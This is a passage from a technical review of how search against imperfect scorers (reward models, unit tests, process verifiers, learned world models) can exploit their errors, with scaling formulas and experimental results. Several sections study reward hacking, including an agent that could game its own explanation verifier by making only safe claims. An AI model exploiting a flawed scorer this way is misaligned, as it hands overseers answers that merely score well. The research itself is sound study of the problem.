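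Reinforcement learning against the same proxies followed a different curve, R = d(α − β log d), with its own constants. At a given KL divergence, it produced less improvement and less overoptimization than best-of-n. Most of that difference disappears when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward rather than KL divergence. On that plot, reinforcement learning starts with a somewhat larger gap between the two rewards but reaches a higher peak gold reward. Best-of-n results are therefore a rough guide to the effects of reinforcement learning against the same proxy at the same proxy reward.

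### How much search a set of preferences supports

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a formula. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL divergence of at most K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. More search helps when K is smaller, but not when log M is smaller, because the scorer then has too little information to choose any better.

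The derivation treats answers as independent draws whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes some fraction p of all possible answers relevant. The first limit comes from the search itself: moving the distribution of answers by K nats cannot raise a bell-curve reward by more than σ√(2K), however good the scorer is. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt. The scorer knows nothing about the others. The best of m independent draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so the gain cannot exceed

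σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show how to choose the comparisons so that the result comes within a constant factor of both limits.

They conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM). For best-of-n, the divergence is close to log n − 1 when n is large, so this budget lets the number of candidates grow in proportion to M, the number of comparisons. However, their guaranteed gain has √M in its formula where the upper limit has M, so ten times as much preference data supports between three and ten times as many candidates. More data raises the gain only slowly. If p were 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the second limit by only 37%.

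The formula gives a trend but not a usable cap, because p is a stylized quantity that nobody has measured for a real system. It also represents everything a reward model can infer about answers it has never seen, which is most of what a real reward model does. In the theory, more search never lowers the expected true reward. The scorer gives each answer the average true reward that the data imply, so the expected proxy reward always equals the expected true reward. This equality is not guaranteed for a trained network, so gold reward can fall as search increases.

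The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model compared up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. For each proxy, the team drew up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

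This is good evidence that the return on preference data diminishes sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and it fit slightly better than √log M when the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies trained on clean labels. All these fits concern the height of the peak, so they do not test the rule that the number of candidates at the peak should grow with M, which matters more to someone choosing a limit on search.

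### What a gold model can stand for

Experiments with a gold model show what happens when a search exploits the difference between a scorer and the source of its training labels. This difference exists in every real system, and the experiments measure it exactly. They leave out a second difference, between the labels and what people want, because the gold model's score defines what counts as good. Gao and colleagues name this omission as their main limitation. Human raters sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good, and a search against a reward model trained on their choices can exploit this too.

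The riddle shows how far this definition can differ from human judgment. The gold model gave "A sponge" a score of 0.48 and the answer about a pothole 0.55. Most people would say the search found the right answer at 10 candidates and lost it by 100, but by the gold model's scores, the search recovered fully at 30,000.

Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models' errors may be correlated. Their proxies and gold model share an architecture. If both overrate length, padding raises the gold reward as well, and the curve misses harm that a person would see. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from a different family (Llama) than their proxies (Qwen), which should reduce this problem but cannot remove it. They leave tests with human preferences to future work. The gold model is also a trained network, and selecting from very many candidates may turn up answers that it too scores inaccurately.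 Gold-model curves are therefore better evidence of the curve's shape, and of how a larger proxy or more data changes it, than of the number of candidates at which people would start to see worse answers.

Checkable problems avoid some of these difficulties because the true reward is whether the answer is right. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* tests six reward models on mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and answering model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, which lets wrong answers win when n is large. Selection using the known right answer kept improving as n grew, even on the datasets where selection by reward model levelled off or got worse, so the decline is not an artefact of using one network to grade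 another. *From Curiosity to Caution* analyses a pessimistic variant of best-of-n meant to prevent this decline.

### Selecting with imperfect checks

Programmers can often score code with unit tests, which are simpler than a reward model. The tests run a program on sample inputs and check the outputs, so the program either passes or fails. In resampling, the model keeps writing programs until one passes. If every program that passed were correct, a weak model with enough attempts might match a strong one.

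Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models resample until a program passed the ordinary tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, then checked the accepted programs with much larger sets of hidden tests. Some programs passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. For example, one task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's function wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

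Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the arithmetic. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that a correct attempt passes, and f the chance that a wrong one passes. An attempt then passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system makes n attempts and submits a random one of those that pass, its chance of submitting a correct answer is

(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

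The first factor is the share of passing attempts that are correct, which does not depend on n. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as n grows. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, correct programs always pass the tests, and 5% of wrong ones also pass. Its accuracy then cannot exceed 0.1/0.145, or 69%, however many attempts it makes. A stronger model that is right 75% of the time does better with a single attempt and no tests.

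On any one task, more attempts against pass-or-fail tests never reduce the chance of submitting a correct program. Such tests can limit the gains from extra attempts, but they do not cause overoptimization, because no program can pass by a wider margin than another and so extra search does not favour more extreme errors. The true reward can still fall if a wrong program is worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a wrong program a penalty of up to 8. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plotted, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even when computation was free. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero.

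The decline comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and each attempt at an easy task has a 50% chance of producing a correct program that passes and a 1% chance of producing a wrong program that passes. On the hard half, these chances are 1% and 4%. If a correct program scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and a task with no passing program scores 0, the average score per task is 0.23 with one attempt, peaks at 0.40 with five, and drops to 0.18 with 100. The first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks. Nearly all later passes are on hard tasks, where four in five passing programs are wrong.

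Models stronger than the 2024 models used in these experiments get more tasks right at the first attempt, but the weakness in the tests remains. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs from 17 models passed the ordinary HumanEval tests. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o, and it rose with the models' accuracy almost without exception. Ten models on MBPP showed the same pattern.

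This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false passes. They measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed. Suppose correct programs always pass. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, it produces 1.8 false passes for every 10 true ones, so 15% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model is safer to use, but the tests are much less likely to catch its wrong programs. An operator who measured the tests' error rate on an old model and then switched to a better one would be relying on a figure that no longer holds.

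When the scorer gives a number, part of this effect is easy to correct by adjusting the passing score, which isn't possible with unit tests. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a large and a small Llama model under 19 reward models. With a fixed passing score, the large model's wrong answers passed more often than the small model's under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this fell to 9 of 19, about what chance would give. The large model's answers had generally scored higher, whether right or wrong.

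Adding checks helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar had eight language models judge answers to math problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct ones by 3%, and hardly changed the final accuracy. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same majority vote lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. It raised final accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 with 64.

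Because the best mix of attempts and checks varies so much, Iyengar proposes measuring it with a method called SPLIT. SPLIT uses a small set of tasks with known answers to estimate how often each model is right and how often each check errs, then divides the budget using an extended version of the formula above. On new tasks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The method needs a test set that resembles the real work and a reliable way to mark it, so it suits programming and mathematics better than tasks like writing a letter to a landlord.

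### When more samples keep helping

The ceiling disappears if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. The standard example is a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. It may fail to confirm some correct proofs, for instance by running out of time, but as Stroebl and colleagues point out, the model can then generate more proofs until one passes. With such a *sound* verifier, more search raises the chance of success towards the chance that the model can produce a correct answer at all. An accepted proof is guaranteed to prove the statement given to the checker, but that statement may not express what the mathematician meant.

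*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compares sound and unsound verifiers directly. Its first result comes from a task of finding a short program that turns given inputs into given outputs. As n grows from 1 to 2,048, selecting programs by running them raises the share of correct outputs from 0.08 to 0.83. With a learned verifier, the share peaks near 512 candidates and then falls to 0.10, which the paper describes as a collapse.

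The graph is little help in predicting what a modern reward model would do, because the experiment's design is so simple. The programs are strings of instructions drawn from a set of six, such as "add 1" or "square", and there are only about 46,000 of them. The learned verifier is a linear formula that counts instructions and adjacent pairs of instructions, so it cannot capture what a program does. Even at the lowest point after the peak, selecting with this verifier works slightly better than picking a single program at random. The graph does show that a very shallow scorer can produce a rise and fall.

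Reddy M and Karmakar then repeated the experiment with about ten billion possible programs, writing down their predictions beforehand. The weak verifier levelled off, although they had predicted that it would collapse again. It was at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that chance could explain. A stronger learned verifier kept improving, from 0.06 to 0.36. The sound verifier improved throughout, as predicted. This larger experiment is better evidence than the first graph, and it suggests that a better scorer can delay any decline until there is more search than people use.

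An imperfect scorer can make best-of-n sampling less efficient even if it never causes the true reward to decline. Assuming normal distributions, a scorer with a correlation of 0.5 with the true reward yields half the gain that a sound verifier does from the same number of candidates. It needs roughly 3,000 candidates to match what the sound verifier achieves with 16.

The same paper tests language models as judges of real code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote up to 48 programs for each problem. A weak judge (the same model) and a stronger one (Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored the programs without running them, and unit tests determined which were correct. With two candidates on MBPP, selection by the weak judge achieved 84% of what a sound verifier would have achieved. With 32 candidates, it achieved 73%. For the stronger judge, the figures were 86% and 82%, a drop that could be chance. A falling percentage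 means that the judge is falling further behind the sound verifier, not that the chosen programs are getting worse.

Reddy M and Karmakar argue that selection is a greater danger here than deliberate deception. When they asked a model to write subtly wrong code to fool the judge, most of the code was correct. When they instead searched 32 ordinary programs for the one that the weak judge most overrated, its score was on average 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they used the test results to find these programs, so 0.53 is the worst error available among the candidates. Best-of-n may produce a smaller error, because it picks the program with the highest score, and that program may deserve its score.

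### A search that missed the expected exploit

In another experiment, the search did not find an exploit that the researchers knew about in advance. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies a language model that designs small machine-learning systems and explains its choices, for example by claiming that a certain input feature matters. A verifier checks each claim by reversing it, say by removing the feature, and measuring how much accuracy drops. The explanation's score is the average drop over all the claims. An agent could exploit this score by making only the safest claims, which would raise the average but make the explanation less informative.

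The team increased the weight of this score in the search objective until its average contribution was dozens of times larger than the variation in accuracy between designs, but the number of claims did not fall significantly on any of the six datasets. When the team told the model how the scoring worked and asked for fewer claims, the number fell by 18% to 35% on four of the six, so the model could use the exploit.

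Lee and colleagues call this null result "largely structural", and their experimental setup supports this. Each run tried at most 38 designs, and the feedback to the model never mentioned the number of claims. Weighting a flawed score heavily changes which candidate wins, but does not by itself make the search generate candidates that exploit the flaw. A search with thousands of candidates, or with feedback that revealed the pattern, would be a harder test.

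The team did see a warning sign after a different change to the set-up, which let the model query the verifier up to four times before committing to a design. On a credit-scoring dataset, the share of tested claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the explanation's score on held-out data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Part of that fall may come from how the verifier scores designs with few features, which the model chose more often when it could query the verifier.

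## Experiments with beam search and tree search

Verifier-guided search, such as beam search, selects among partial answers. This helps it find answers that the model would rarely write in a single attempt, but each selection is also another chance for a verifier error to make the final answer worse.

### How pruning can lose the right answer

In each round, beam search extends its partial solutions by one step and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. The model therefore doesn't have to get every step right in a single attempt. If a solution takes ten steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, on average only one complete solution in 1,024 is correct. Best-of-n needs about a thousand candidates for a good chance of including one. With a perfect verifier, a program could resample each step until it was right, which would take about 20 single-step samples in all.

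Repeated selection compounds the optimization pressure on the score. If the search keeps a quarter of its candidates in each round, ten rounds can make a particular solution up to 4^10 (about a million) times as likely as in the base distribution. Best-of-n with 256 candidates can make it at most 256 times as likely. Search can therefore favor bad solutions with high scores, as well as good ones, much more strongly than best-of-n can.

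Pruning can also lose a correct answer permanently, which doesn't happen in best-of-n. A correct answer with a low score stays in a best-of-n pool, where a majority vote or a better scorer might still find it. In beam search, once the program has deleted every partial solution that could lead to a correct answer, accurate scores in later rounds can't bring one back. If this has a 5% chance of happening in each round, the search loses the answer 40% of the time over ten rounds and 79% over thirty. Keeping more partial solutions in each round reduces the risk. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) points out that one overrated path can make a search that keeps only one path fail, while a search that keeps w paths fails only if w hopeless paths outrank every promising one.

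*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a beam search that scores partial answers by how probable the model finds them, and estimates those probabilities from samples. In one constructed case, the right continuation has a 1-in-50 chance at each step, and the search still has at least a 50% chance of losing the right answer with 150 samples per step. Rare continuations that happen to be sampled look more probable than they are, and they crowd out the right one. Discarding continuations that are sampled too seldom removes most of this problem, and the filtered search can then handle long answers with far less computation than best-of-n. However, the proof assumes that the opening of the correct answer is, at every length, more probable than any other opening. The correct answer must therefore already be the model's single most probable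 one, which is a strong assumption for hard problems.

### Earlier cases in games and translation

Long before language models existed, researchers found that deeper search could make decisions worse. A game-playing program typically looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backwards, assuming each player will choose the best available move. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proved that for an infinite class of games, looking further ahead brings the program's choices closer to random, unless the search reaches the end of the game. As the search gets deeper, all the available moves become increasingly likely to receive the same estimated value, so the program has no basis for choosing among them.

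The errors in Nau's model are independent, and the harm comes from how the program combines many of them. At worst, the program does no better than chance. Nau also noted that chess and checkers did not seem to have the problem. A later paper, *Causes of Pathology in Games*, describes a game that is closely related to a pathological one but showed no such effect in simulations, so a game's structure matters as well as the quality of the estimates.

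Machine translation provides a closer parallel. A neural translation system writes a sentence word by word, and beam search looks for the sentence to which the system assigns the highest probability. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) varied the beam width for eight language pairs. In almost all cases, translation quality fell once the beam exceeded an optimal width, which ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams found shorter translations. Each additional word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so a thorough search for the most probable sentence favours translations that leave something out.

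Adjusting the score for length moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still dropped at larger widths. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) reports that a better stopping rule improved the length-adjusted method by 0.9 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The proxy reward here is the model's own probability, and its error is always a bias towards shorter translations.

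### Process reward models and larger budgets

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition-style mathematics problems, using a PaLM 2 model and budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search was clearly better with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and with large budgets it often did worse than best-of-n.

The pattern depended on problem difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them without help. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not. On the next two levels, beam search outperformed best-of-n throughout that range, and on the hardest level neither method made much progress. They suggest that the verifier already judges most easy solutions correctly, so further optimization mainly amplifies its quirks. The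 search returned some solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content and others that were only one or two steps long.

Lookahead search generally did worst, which Snell and colleagues take as a sign that the most powerful optimizer exploits the verifier most. But looking three steps ahead quadruples the computation per beam, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 beams. The poor result could come from having fewer beams, from exploitation, or both. The decline on easy problems is better evidence of exploitation, because it appears within a single method as its budget grows.

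*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a wider range of search methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using one Qwen model and its matching process reward model. Best-of-n with eight candidates got 72.7% of the answers right, compared with 71.9% for the best beam search and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search. These differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight best-of-n candidates was correct 79.8% of the time, so the reward model's selection errors lowered the best-of-n score by about 7 percentage points.

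The likely reason is that verifiers judge early steps less reliably than late ones. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Unlike best-of-n, beam search has to rely on those early scores. Monte Carlo tree search, which used scores only for finished solutions in this experiment, had the best average rank of the tree searches. In a search that kept one candidate at each step, accuracy barely changed when the number of candidates rose from 6 to 20 (71.6% and 71.2%). This plateau shows wasted computation rather than overoptimization.

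### Falling behind repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling. They used two open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). Their verifiers were an outcome value model, which estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in the right answer, and a process reward model.

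On GSM8K, with one finished solution per problem, search guided by the process reward model was more than 20 percentage points ahead of a single unguided attempt. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind repeated sampling, and at 32 it was about 5 points behind. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the outcome value model at only 4 solutions and was about 20 points ahead at 32. The gap was wider on harder problems, as these results for DeepSeekMath on the five difficulty levels of MATH show.

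| Verifier | Finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

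The table shows the lead of search over repeated sampling in percentage points of *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. Coverage under repeated sampling keeps rising with more attempts, so search can fall far behind even while its own coverage improves. The deficits in the table therefore do not mean that search was producing worse answers than before. They are still striking because search generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept, and so did more work per finished solution. Coverage also leaves out the choice of a final answer, so a user who receives only one solution benefits from high coverage only if something can pick out a correct one.

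Another experiment by Yu and colleagues is relevant to absolute decline. They fixed the number of survivors at 8 and increased the number of candidates the verifier chose them from. This makes the selection stricter without adding finished solutions. Coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell.

To find out why searches failed, the team had the model complete partial solutions several times each, and counted a partial solution as workable if any completion reached the right answer. Between 77% and 89% of failures with the outcome value model were selection failures, in which the model had written workable partial solutions but the verifier's ranking had removed them all. In the rest, the model had not written a workable partial solution at some step. Some labels may be wrong, since a few completions can all miss the right answer even when the partial solution is workable, but the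 gap between the two kinds of failure is large.

Yu and colleagues then replaced strict ranking with random sampling that favored higher-scoring paths. In the most random version, a path with a score of 1 was only about 11% more likely to be drawn than a path with a score of 0. Even this near-random sampling kept at least one workable path more often than strict ranking did, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 6.1 on MATH. The gain was 11.2 points when the team tested the model on problems at a difficulty level absent from its training. If the verifier's errors were independent and its scores at all informative, the top 8 paths would include a workable one at least as often as a random 8. The verifier probably overrated whole groups of similar paths, which then filled all 8 places. The team measured these gains in single rounds of selection and did not test whether they led to more correct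 final answers.

### A formula for beam width

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* proposes a formula for the number of candidates at which search stops helping. Among n candidates, one is correct and the others are wrong. The true quality of the correct one is higher by Δ, and every score includes independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of the n − 1 wrong candidates gets a boost from noise of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), while the correct one, being a single draw, gets no boost on average. The boost equals the gap in quality when

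n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The limit rises very steeply with the quality of the verifier. In the paper's experiments, a beam of width k chooses among k² candidates, so the limit on width is the square root of n̂, rounded down. The last two columns of the table compare choosing by score with choosing at random, under the same assumptions.

| Δ/σ | Limit on candidates (n̂) | Limit on beam width | Chance that the correct one scores highest | Chance that a random pick is correct |
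|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 63% | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 71% | 13% |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | 69% | 1% |

Choosing by score is still far better than choosing at random at the supposed limit, n̂, and beyond it. With Δ/σ = 1 and 16 candidates, the highest-scoring candidate is the correct one about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. The formula gives roughly the number of candidates at which the best wrong candidate's score catches up with the correct one's, which is different from the number at which selection starts to do harm. The paper notes that n̂ is a lower bound on the safe number of candidates, but elsewhere describes search beyond n̂ as harmful.

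The set-up also makes large pools look worse than they are, because every added candidate is wrong. In a real search, the extra candidates come from the same model, so the proportion of correct ones stays about the same. With independent bell-curve noise of equal size, choosing from a larger pool then raises accuracy, as in the theory of best-of-n. If each score is a path's true chance of success plus independent noise, the paths that survive a round of pruning are on average at least as promising as random ones. The search as a whole therefore can't do worse than a single draw.

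The experiments used 5,975 questions in ten subjects from the MR-BEN benchmark and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One set of searches scored partial solutions by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it. The other set scored them with a process reward model trained on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
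|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Searching by perplexity did not improve Qwen's score and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With the process reward model, all three improved, by up to 8.9 points. The quality of the scorer matters more than the width of the beam. But the results do not test the formula, because the team did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred the limits from the outcomes, and the searches with the process reward model still performed best at width 4, the widest the team could run.

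If the declines under perplexity are real, noise of the kind in the formula cannot explain them, because with such noise a search would still do at least as well as a single draw. A systematic error could explain them if, for example, perplexity favours smooth, predictable sentences whether or not they are true. The declines are somewhat uncertain, since the standard error of accuracy at width 4 is 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. A subject-by-subject comparison might be more precise than these figures suggest.

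The paper's case study has a similar weakness. In 25 biology questions that a single draw answered correctly and the wide search got wrong, the wrong path consistently had the better perplexity score. This would happen even with random errors, because a search that maximizes a score will usually return higher-scoring paths than a process that ignores it. The top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of selections, which is a more useful finding because an operator can check such margins without knowing the right answers. Very small margins are a sign that the score barely distinguishes the candidates.

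### Steps that are correct but useless

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of systematic error. It tested a small Qwen mathematics model on five benchmarks, two in mathematics and one each in science, common sense and logic. One beam search scored paths by whether each step was correct, and another by a prediction of whether the path would end in the right answer. Both kept 5 paths and tried 5 next steps for each.

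| Method | MATH | Science | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 70.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% |
| Beam search on step correctness | 77.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| Beam search on predicted outcome | 80.1% | 64.8% | 58.7% |
| Majority vote of 25 answers | 76.5% | 63.4% | 56.2% |

On science questions, search guided by step correctness lowered final-answer accuracy by 11 points compared with no search, and runs varied by less than one point. In tests on 100 questions from each benchmark, as search increased, accuracy began to fall at about 3 paths with 3 candidates each on science, and at about 5 on a harder mathematics benchmark. Beam search stayed competitive on MATH, which resembles the verifier's training data.

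A search can fail even when the verifier judges steps accurately. In one example, the problem asked how many consecutive terms of a certain sequence could be prime. The beam search wrote out one term after another, up to the 21st, and the verifier gave these steps its top score of 1.000. Each step was correct, but none brought the solution closer to a proof. A score for correctness rewards safe, trivial steps, so harder search finds more of them. The predictor of final outcomes penalizes steps that make no progress, which may be why the same search algorithm gained almost 9 points on science with that predictor instead.

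### Sampling instead of pruning

Fadeeva and colleagues propose a method that accepts or rejects each step at random, based on its scores. The program multiplies the step's correctness score by its predicted chance of success and raises the product to a power α. It accepts the step with that probability; otherwise, the model writes another. With scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability is 72% if α is 1 but only 4% if α is 10, so a higher α makes the method rely more on the verifier. After five rejections, the program picks one of the five steps by weighted random choice. It generates five complete solutions independently in this way and returns the most common answer.

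With α = 10, the method averaged 63.1% on the five benchmarks, the best result in the comparison. Raising α to 20 lowered the average to 62.5%. Beam search reached 60.8% when given the same two scores and the same final vote, so replacing pruning with random sampling added about 2 points, only part of the gain over ordinary beam search. The supporting theorem shows that accepted steps follow exactly the intended distribution if the scores are accurate, but it doesn't cover steps chosen by the fallback lottery, which made up two-thirds of steps on average at α = 10.

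The team also added random noise to the verifiers' scores. Accuracy generally fell as the noise increased, but the sampling method held up comparatively well, especially on science questions, where beam search lost more. This tests resistance to independent errors on top of any systematic errors the verifiers already had. It provides little evidence about how the methods would perform with a verifier that is wrong in a consistent direction.

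Another proposal, by Joo and Klabjan, keeps paths that score high but differ from one another, so a single error that affects many similar paths is less likely to affect every path kept. The method needs no new training. It improved search with process reward models by 17–35% on average and beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings.

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) let the program erase steps. They show why this helps with a toy task of writing strings of the letters a and b, in which every string should be equally likely. Suppose a verifier overrates partial strings ending in a by 10%. A program that follows it letter by letter writes a about 52% of the time. This bias is hard to notice in a short string, but a string of 10,000 letters would have about 240 too many a's, an excess of nearly five standard deviations. Their algorithm moves at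 random through the tree of partial answers, sometimes adding a step and sometimes deleting the last one. They prove that in the long run, finished answers appear in the right proportions even if the scores along the way are somewhat wrong. The guarantee depends on accurate scores for finished answers, so the algorithm removes the damage done by pruning but, like best-of-n, remains vulnerable to a flawed final score.

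Randomness does not help much if the verifier scores solutions by the wrong criterion. One question in Fadeeva and colleagues' science benchmark was whether the word "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically, but the verifier gave higher scores to solutions that considered whether pink had anything to do with parrots or property. A majority vote of the model's unguided answers was correct, while the vote weighted by the verifier's scores and the new sampling method were both wrong.

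## Experiments with planners in learned world models

Unlike a verifier, which scores existing text, a planner scores future events that it predicts with a learned world model. Harder search can therefore find actions whose consequences the model predicts badly. Experiments on such planners are the nearest available test of LeCun's proposed architecture, and he co-authored the study that measures this failure most directly.

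### How the planner chooses its actions

In PushT, a standard simulated task, an agent has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner receives one image of the current scene and one of the goal. In the system that Agrawal and colleagues study, a fixed encoder turns each image into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that summarizes it. The world model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Applying the model repeatedly to a sequence of actions gives a predicted final state ẑ, and the planner looks for the sequence that minimizes

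‖ẑ − z_goal‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted final state and the latent state of the goal image. Engineers call the cycle of planning, acting briefly and planning again model predictive control. LeCun's name for a model that predicts latent states instead of pixels is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

Gradient-based planning repeatedly adjusts one action sequence. It needs a differentiable world model because the planner calculates how a small change in each action would change the predicted distance. The cross-entropy method needs no derivatives. It draws many action sequences from a bell curve, runs each through the world model, keeps the best few and fits a new bell curve to them. After several rounds, it returns the average of the last group it kept.

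For the simulated tasks, Agrawal and colleagues let the gradient planner adjust one sequence 100 times. The cross-entropy method tried 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and kept the best 30 each time. In total, it tried 9,000 sequences, compared with 100 for the gradient planner.

### The model-simulator gap

A world model learns to predict the next state in recordings, often of experts performing a task. It may therefore predict poorly for the odd action sequences that a search may try. To find out how much this matters, Agrawal and colleagues measured the *model-simulator gap*, which is a plan's distance to the goal in the simulator minus its distance in the world model. A large positive gap means the plan works much better in the model than in the simulator.

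They tracked the gap on 50 new cases of PointMaze, where a ball must reach a target in a maze. As the gradient planner kept adjusting its actions, the predicted distance fell, but the distance in the simulator did not fall with it, so the gap grew. With the cross-entropy method, the two distances fell together and there was almost no gap.

The cross-entropy method tried 90 times as many sequences, so anyone judging by the number of candidates would have expected the opposite result. Optimization strength can't be measured by counting candidates alone, because how the optimizer moves through the space of actions also affects which of the model's errors it finds.

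Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Gradient descent can move smoothly into latent states unlike any in the training data. The predicted distance may also be a rough function of the actions, with many small dips where gradient descent gets stuck, and some of these dips may exist only in the model. Averaging probably also protects the cross-entropy method. Random samples rarely land in a narrow dip, and if one does, averaging it with 29 others removes most of its influence. Averaging would not help with an error that covers a broad region, because all 30 sequences could share it.

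The gap measurements come from one simple maze. When each action has many parts, random sampling can miss good plans as easily as it misses the world model's errors. On a task of predicting human body movements, where each action consists of 48 numbers, the cross-entropy method ended further from the target pose at the longest horizon than gradient-based planning with the same world model.

### Retraining the world model

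Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of making the world model safer to search. In *online world modeling*, they ran the gradient planner's plans in the simulator and trained the world model on what happened. This directly covers the unusual states that the planner visits, but it requires a simulator.

*Adversarial world modeling* needs only the original recordings. For each recorded state z, action a and next state z′, the training program looks for small changes δ₁ and δ₂ that make the prediction as bad as possible, then adjusts the world model f to reduce

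max over small δ₁, δ₂ of ‖f(z + δ₁, a + δ₂) − z′‖².

Finding the true maximum would be slow, so the program approximates it with a single gradient step. The training makes predictions less sensitive to small changes in the actions, which smooths out the dips where gradient descent gets stuck.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, online training | Gradient planner, adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
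|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
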